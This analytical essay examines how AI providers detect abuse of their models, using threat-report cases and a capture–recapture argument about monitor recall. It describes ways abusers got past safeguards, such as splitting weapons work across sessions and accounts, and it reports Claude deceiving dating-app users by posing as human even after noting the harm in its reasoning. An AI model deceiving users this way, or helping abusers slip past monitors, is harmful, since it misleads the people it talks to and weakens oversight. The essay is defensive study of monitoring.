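A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per person.

According to Anthropic, the fraud wasn't visible inside any exchange. Claude had instructions never to admit that it was automated and to deflect requests for video calls. An ordinary role-play app whose users know they are talking to an AI could use similar instructions. The fraud differed from such an app in its advertising and payment system, which aren't part of a conversation with a persona.

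Reading more conversations in full might therefore have helped little, because they all would have looked like role-play. The studio's programming work was more revealing. It included a feature that changed the apps' appearance during app store review, and code that made the apps look less alike. A provider would have had to link the accounts used to write this code to those used to run the personas.

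Anthropic doesn't say that it found the campaign this way, but it says most of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, which it often disrupts by looking for general account abuse. So Anthropic may have banned the accounts based on evidence of how the studio got access rather than what the studio did to the apps' users.

In a few sampled exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness. Such reasoning may be another signal, since a provider can have a monitor read it along with the answer. Anthropic gives no count of these exchanges, so it is unclear how often the signal would appear or how many honest role-play apps it would flag.

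### Work divided among sessions and accounts

A weapons cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It assigned separate Claude instances to programming, research and review, and divided the work so that no session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but not all.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket before Anthropic stopped it. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was using Claude again to find out why. By the time of the bans, it had also built simulation software that runs without Claude. Anthropic says only that it found the cell during internal investigations into suspected weapons development. Anthropic has since launched classifiers for weapons work, which may catch openly military requests but will have more trouble with ordinary-looking control software.

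In an Iranian surveillance case, Claude refused nine out of ten obviously malicious requests from the user, GTG-30006. Anthropic reports that its safeguards were less consistent in later sessions, when the user broke the work into smaller pieces, but it gives no refusal rate for those sessions. The case therefore confirms that decomposition helps real abusers, but not how much it helps them.

Dividing work among many accounts can keep the volume in each one low. One person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake political news with a program that requested 15 headlines and three stories at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or 100 batches, an average of three to four per account. A threshold based on each account's volume would have missed this. However, the batches all had the same unusual format, and that kind of similarity can link accounts by content.

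### What started the investigations

Anthropic is more open about detection in its nine influence cases, which involve propaganda and fake public opinion. It attributes two to "internal detections" and five to internal or ongoing investigations. The other two began with outside tips.

One tip, from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates Russian influence, led Anthropic to an account writing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of the text looked like the work of a local journalist, so a monitor reading it would have had little reason to suspect a foreign state. The other tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed a previously banned group returning to its platform. Anthropic then found an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics in batches of 50.

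These two cases are evidence that Anthropic's monitoring missed campaigns, at least until the tips arrived. Anthropic selected the cases for publication, so two in nine is not a reliable estimate of its miss rate. An "internal investigation" could also have started with a classifier flag, a cluster of similar accounts or an analyst's hunch, and each would support a different conclusion about which monitors work.

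### Cases from Google and OpenAI

Other companies' reports offer a partial check on this pattern. The security news site CyberInsider describes a case from Google's September 2026 threat report in which a criminal used several cooperating agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. A monitor that needs weeks of account history would be too slow to catch such an operation, which supports the point about speed.

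Google's findings come partly from its platform defenses and partly from Mandiant, its incident-response business, which investigates break-ins for victims. A company with only API traffic lacks the evidence from such investigations. Malware that calls an AI model can be particularly informative because its code can reveal the connection. In June 2025, Google identified PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program whose code showed that it prompted Gemini to rewrite it so that antivirus software wouldn't recognize it. Google disabled the assets behind the program, which was still in development and couldn't yet compromise a victim's device.

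OpenAI has also matched ChatGPT accounts to evidence from outside the service. Its *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with groups tracked by the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. At least one account was registered with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages. This linked the account to an attack that took place entirely outside ChatGPT.

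Campaigns often use models from more than one AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers may use different models at different stages of their work. The dating-app studio used Claude to run the personas and other companies' models to suggest replies and edit pictures. Each provider therefore had only part of the campaign in its logs, however well it linked its own accounts.

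Some of a campaign's work may involve no AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research center that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Much of its published material was apparently original work by local researchers who didn't know whom they were working for. ChatGPT helped with other parts, such as fake leaked documents. A complete record of the operatives' ChatGPT use would therefore have left out much of what the center did.

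Like Anthropic's, these cases show that agents can do damage within hours and that evidence from outside the traffic often helps. They are too few to establish whether other providers usually detect abuse at the level of the exchange, the session or the account.

### Why published cases can't give a recall figure

Published reports cover some of the campaigns a provider caught and don't show how many it missed. A provider that published 10 cases could have caught 10 of 12 campaigns or 10 of 1,000.

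The published cases are also unlikely to resemble the ones that went undetected. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Routine abuse, such as small-scale fraud, may be missing from the report even when Anthropic's monitors detect it.

Careless people are probably overrepresented in these reports too, because someone who never states a purpose is harder to catch. The Bangladeshi operator named a program "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake." Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers but named their institutions in conversations with Claude. A Russian buyer of military goods had Claude write briefings that openly described how to evade European trade controls. Anthropic observes that open malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated user.

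Monitors have more chances to detect long campaigns than short ones. Suppose a provider has a 5% chance each day of detecting any active campaign. It will catch about 66% of campaigns that last three weeks (1 − 0.95²¹) but only 5% of those that last one day. If the two kinds are equally common, about 93% of the detected campaigns will be three-week ones. A reader of the provider's reports could easily conclude that abuse usually takes weeks, even though half of all campaigns lasted only a day.

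The reports are no more informative about false alarms. None of the investigations discussed here cleared an honest customer, so they can't be used to estimate precision. The closest example is Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That result is a reason not to treat an institution's name as proof of misuse, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 it acted against.

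A precise account of what triggered an alarm would help the next abuser avoid it, and a list of missed campaigns would be embarrassing, so companies have reasons not to publish either. They could still publish the time between a campaign's first known request and its first flag, which would reveal much less about the monitor.

### What outside evidence can reveal about misses

Victims can establish that an attack happened even if no monitor flagged it. Their logs may contain the intruder's commands, network addresses and malware, but they rarely show which AI model, if any, produced the commands. By contrast, the owner of a stolen API key can trace unexplained usage to a particular provider, because it appears in the owner's records.

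Security firms can link victims to each other and identify infrastructure that a provider can search for in its logs. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft described the attacks on hotel Wi-Fi that the Russian group GTG-20006 used to deliver malware. Anthropic mentions Microsoft's report but doesn't say whether it had already found the group when the report came out. If it hadn't, the case would be a detection failure that Microsoft helped to correct.

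Police can obtain the strongest evidence, because a seized computer may hold the attacker's prompts, API keys and agent software. These would show which services the attacker used and for how long. If the provider still had its records, it could then check whether its monitors had flagged any of that traffic. Publicity can also reveal abuse that monitors missed, as it did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. Anthropic doesn't say that police or a victim first exposed any of the campaigns in its September report.

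With enough outside cases, a provider could estimate its recall:

estimated recall = outside cases the provider had already detected ÷ all outside cases that used its model

A provider can estimate its recall, the share of abuse campaigns it detects, by checking how many of the campaigns documented by others it had already found. If security firms and police document 40 campaigns that used its model, and the provider had found 30 of them without their help, its estimated recall is 75%. If it has found 90 campaigns in total, the estimate implies that there were about 120 and that it missed about 30. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations.

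The estimate will be too high if the same campaigns are easy for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 conspicuous campaigns and 100 quiet ones. The provider finds 80 conspicuous campaigns and 20 quiet ones, so its true recall is 50%. Outside investigators find 50 conspicuous campaigns and five quiet ones. If the two searches are otherwise independent, the provider will already know about 40 of those 50 and one of those five, or 41 out of 55, which gives an estimated recall of about 75%.

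A campaign that a provider found through an outside tip has to count as a miss in this calculation, so providers would also need to record who found each campaign first. Anthropic comes close to doing this for its influence cases but mostly omits it for its cyber cases, which involved the most autonomous agents and the largest thefts.
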